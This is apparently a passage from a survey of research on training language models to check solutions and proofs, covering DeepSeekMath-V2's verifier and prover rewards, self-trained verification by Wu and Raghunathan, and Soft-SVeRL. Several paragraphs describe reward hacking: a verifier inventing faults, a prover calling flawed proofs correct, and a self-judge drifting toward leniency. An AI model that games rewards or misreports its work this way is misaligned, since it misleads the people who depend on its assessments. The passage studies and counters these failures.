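Models trained only to judge solved about as many problems as models trained only to solve, and they used fewer tokens, about a quarter as many at 7B. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the best average accuracy for the smallest and largest models, 22.7% and 40.3%, and nearly the best at 3B.

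The paper's claim that learning to solve problems doesn't teach a model to judge solutions holds for the smaller models. At 7B, training to solve improved verdicts almost as much as training to judge did, so the difference may shrink further in larger models.

The better judgement seems to help during reasoning too. When the 7B model continued from reasoning that contained planted mistakes, it reached the right answer more often after training to judge than after training to solve. The test included no error-free versions for comparison, so some of the gain may reflect better solving. All the tests were in mathematics.

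### DeepSeekMath-V2: rewarding an honest assessment

A reward based only on a verdict of right or wrong gives no credit for finding the actual mistake, and a correct final answer can come from faulty reasoning. Both problems are acute in proofs, which often have no final answer to compare. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to check proofs and then used it to train a model to write them.

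Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs 1 if complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors and 0 if they had fatal ones. The verifier learned to describe a proof's faults and predict its score. But it could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right low score and inventing the fault. A second model, the meta-verifier, therefore judged whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. Adding this judgement to the reward raised the meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, without making the predicted scores less accurate.

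The prover writes a proof followed by an assessment of it. Before training, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Its reward is

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment score

The assessment score is high only if the predicted score is close to the verifier's and the reported faults are real. If the assessment is otherwise sound, the possible rewards are:

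| Proof | Prover's assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1.00 |
| Correct | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed, naming the flaw | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Correct | 0 |

With these weights, calling a proof correct has a higher expected reward than calling it flawed only if the chance that it is correct exceeds 50%. The prover gets an even higher reward by fixing a flaw before it finishes. Like the confession method, this rewards an honest report, but here a single reward covers both the report and the work.

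After training, the prover could improve its proofs without the separate verifier. On problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, average scores rose as it revised its proofs up to seven times, guided only by its own assessments. The proofs it rated highest scored much higher than its average. DeepSeek's verifier assigned these scores, so they would not reflect any errors that the prover had learned from it to overlook. Human experts graded the model's competition proofs. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest. For these competitions, it started with 64 proofs per problem, wrote 64 analyses of each proof, and ran up to 16 rounds of refinement.

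The results show that the prover can detect errors well and make useful repairs without outside help, on a task where checking is hard. Shao and colleagues do not compare it with a prover trained on proof scores alone, so the contribution of the 0.24 is unknown. They also tested only mathematical proofs.

### Learning to solve with a checker in the loop

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, found a way to train a model to give useful criticism without human graders. A model that can't find the flaw in a solution can often find it when given a correct solution to compare. They gave one copy of Qwen3-8B the correct solution and trained another copy, which did not have it, to produce the same feedback. They completed the training by rewarding correct verdicts.

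They tested this on mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B solved less than 20% of the time. After 20 rounds of feedback and revision, accuracy was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. To separate repair from detection, they supplied true verdicts and varied only the comments. Comments from an untrained model raised accuracy by 5.2 points over a bare notice that the solution seemed wrong. Comments from the trained model added another 3.2 points, so the training improved the diagnosis as well as the verdict.

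This arrangement is not strictly intrinsic, because the solver and the verifier are separately trained copies. But Wu and Raghunathan also trained the solver inside the loop, rewarding the correctness of its revised answers, and in one version the solver supplied its own feedback throughout. These are average accuracies over the hard problems and a set that Qwen3-8B had never solved in 32 tries:

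| Training | First answer (%) | After 20 rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only, until progress stopped | 23.7 | 30.4 |
| Then in the loop with its own feedback | 29.8 | 39.4 |
| Then in the loop with the trained verifier | 31.2 | 43.3 |

Of the second row's 9-point gain over the first, 6.1 points come from better first answers and 2.9 from more productive revision. Continuing the ordinary training for the same length of time produced no gain. Practice at revising can evidently help a model get the next problem right the first time, as Kang and colleagues suggested about reflective traces.

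The method also worked on science questions, where the trained verifier raised accuracy on the hardest group from 1.5% to 21.0%. Wu and Raghunathan applied the whole method again to those questions, so the result does not show that a verifier trained on mathematics can check science.

When the same weights produce both the solutions and the verdicts that reward them, training can increase the reward by making the model a more lenient judge. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) counters this by averaging several verdicts on each response, continuing to train the judge on examples with known labels, and penalizing approval of work that fails. An answer key prevents this drift in mathematics, but open-ended work has no key, so the labelled examples have to take its place.
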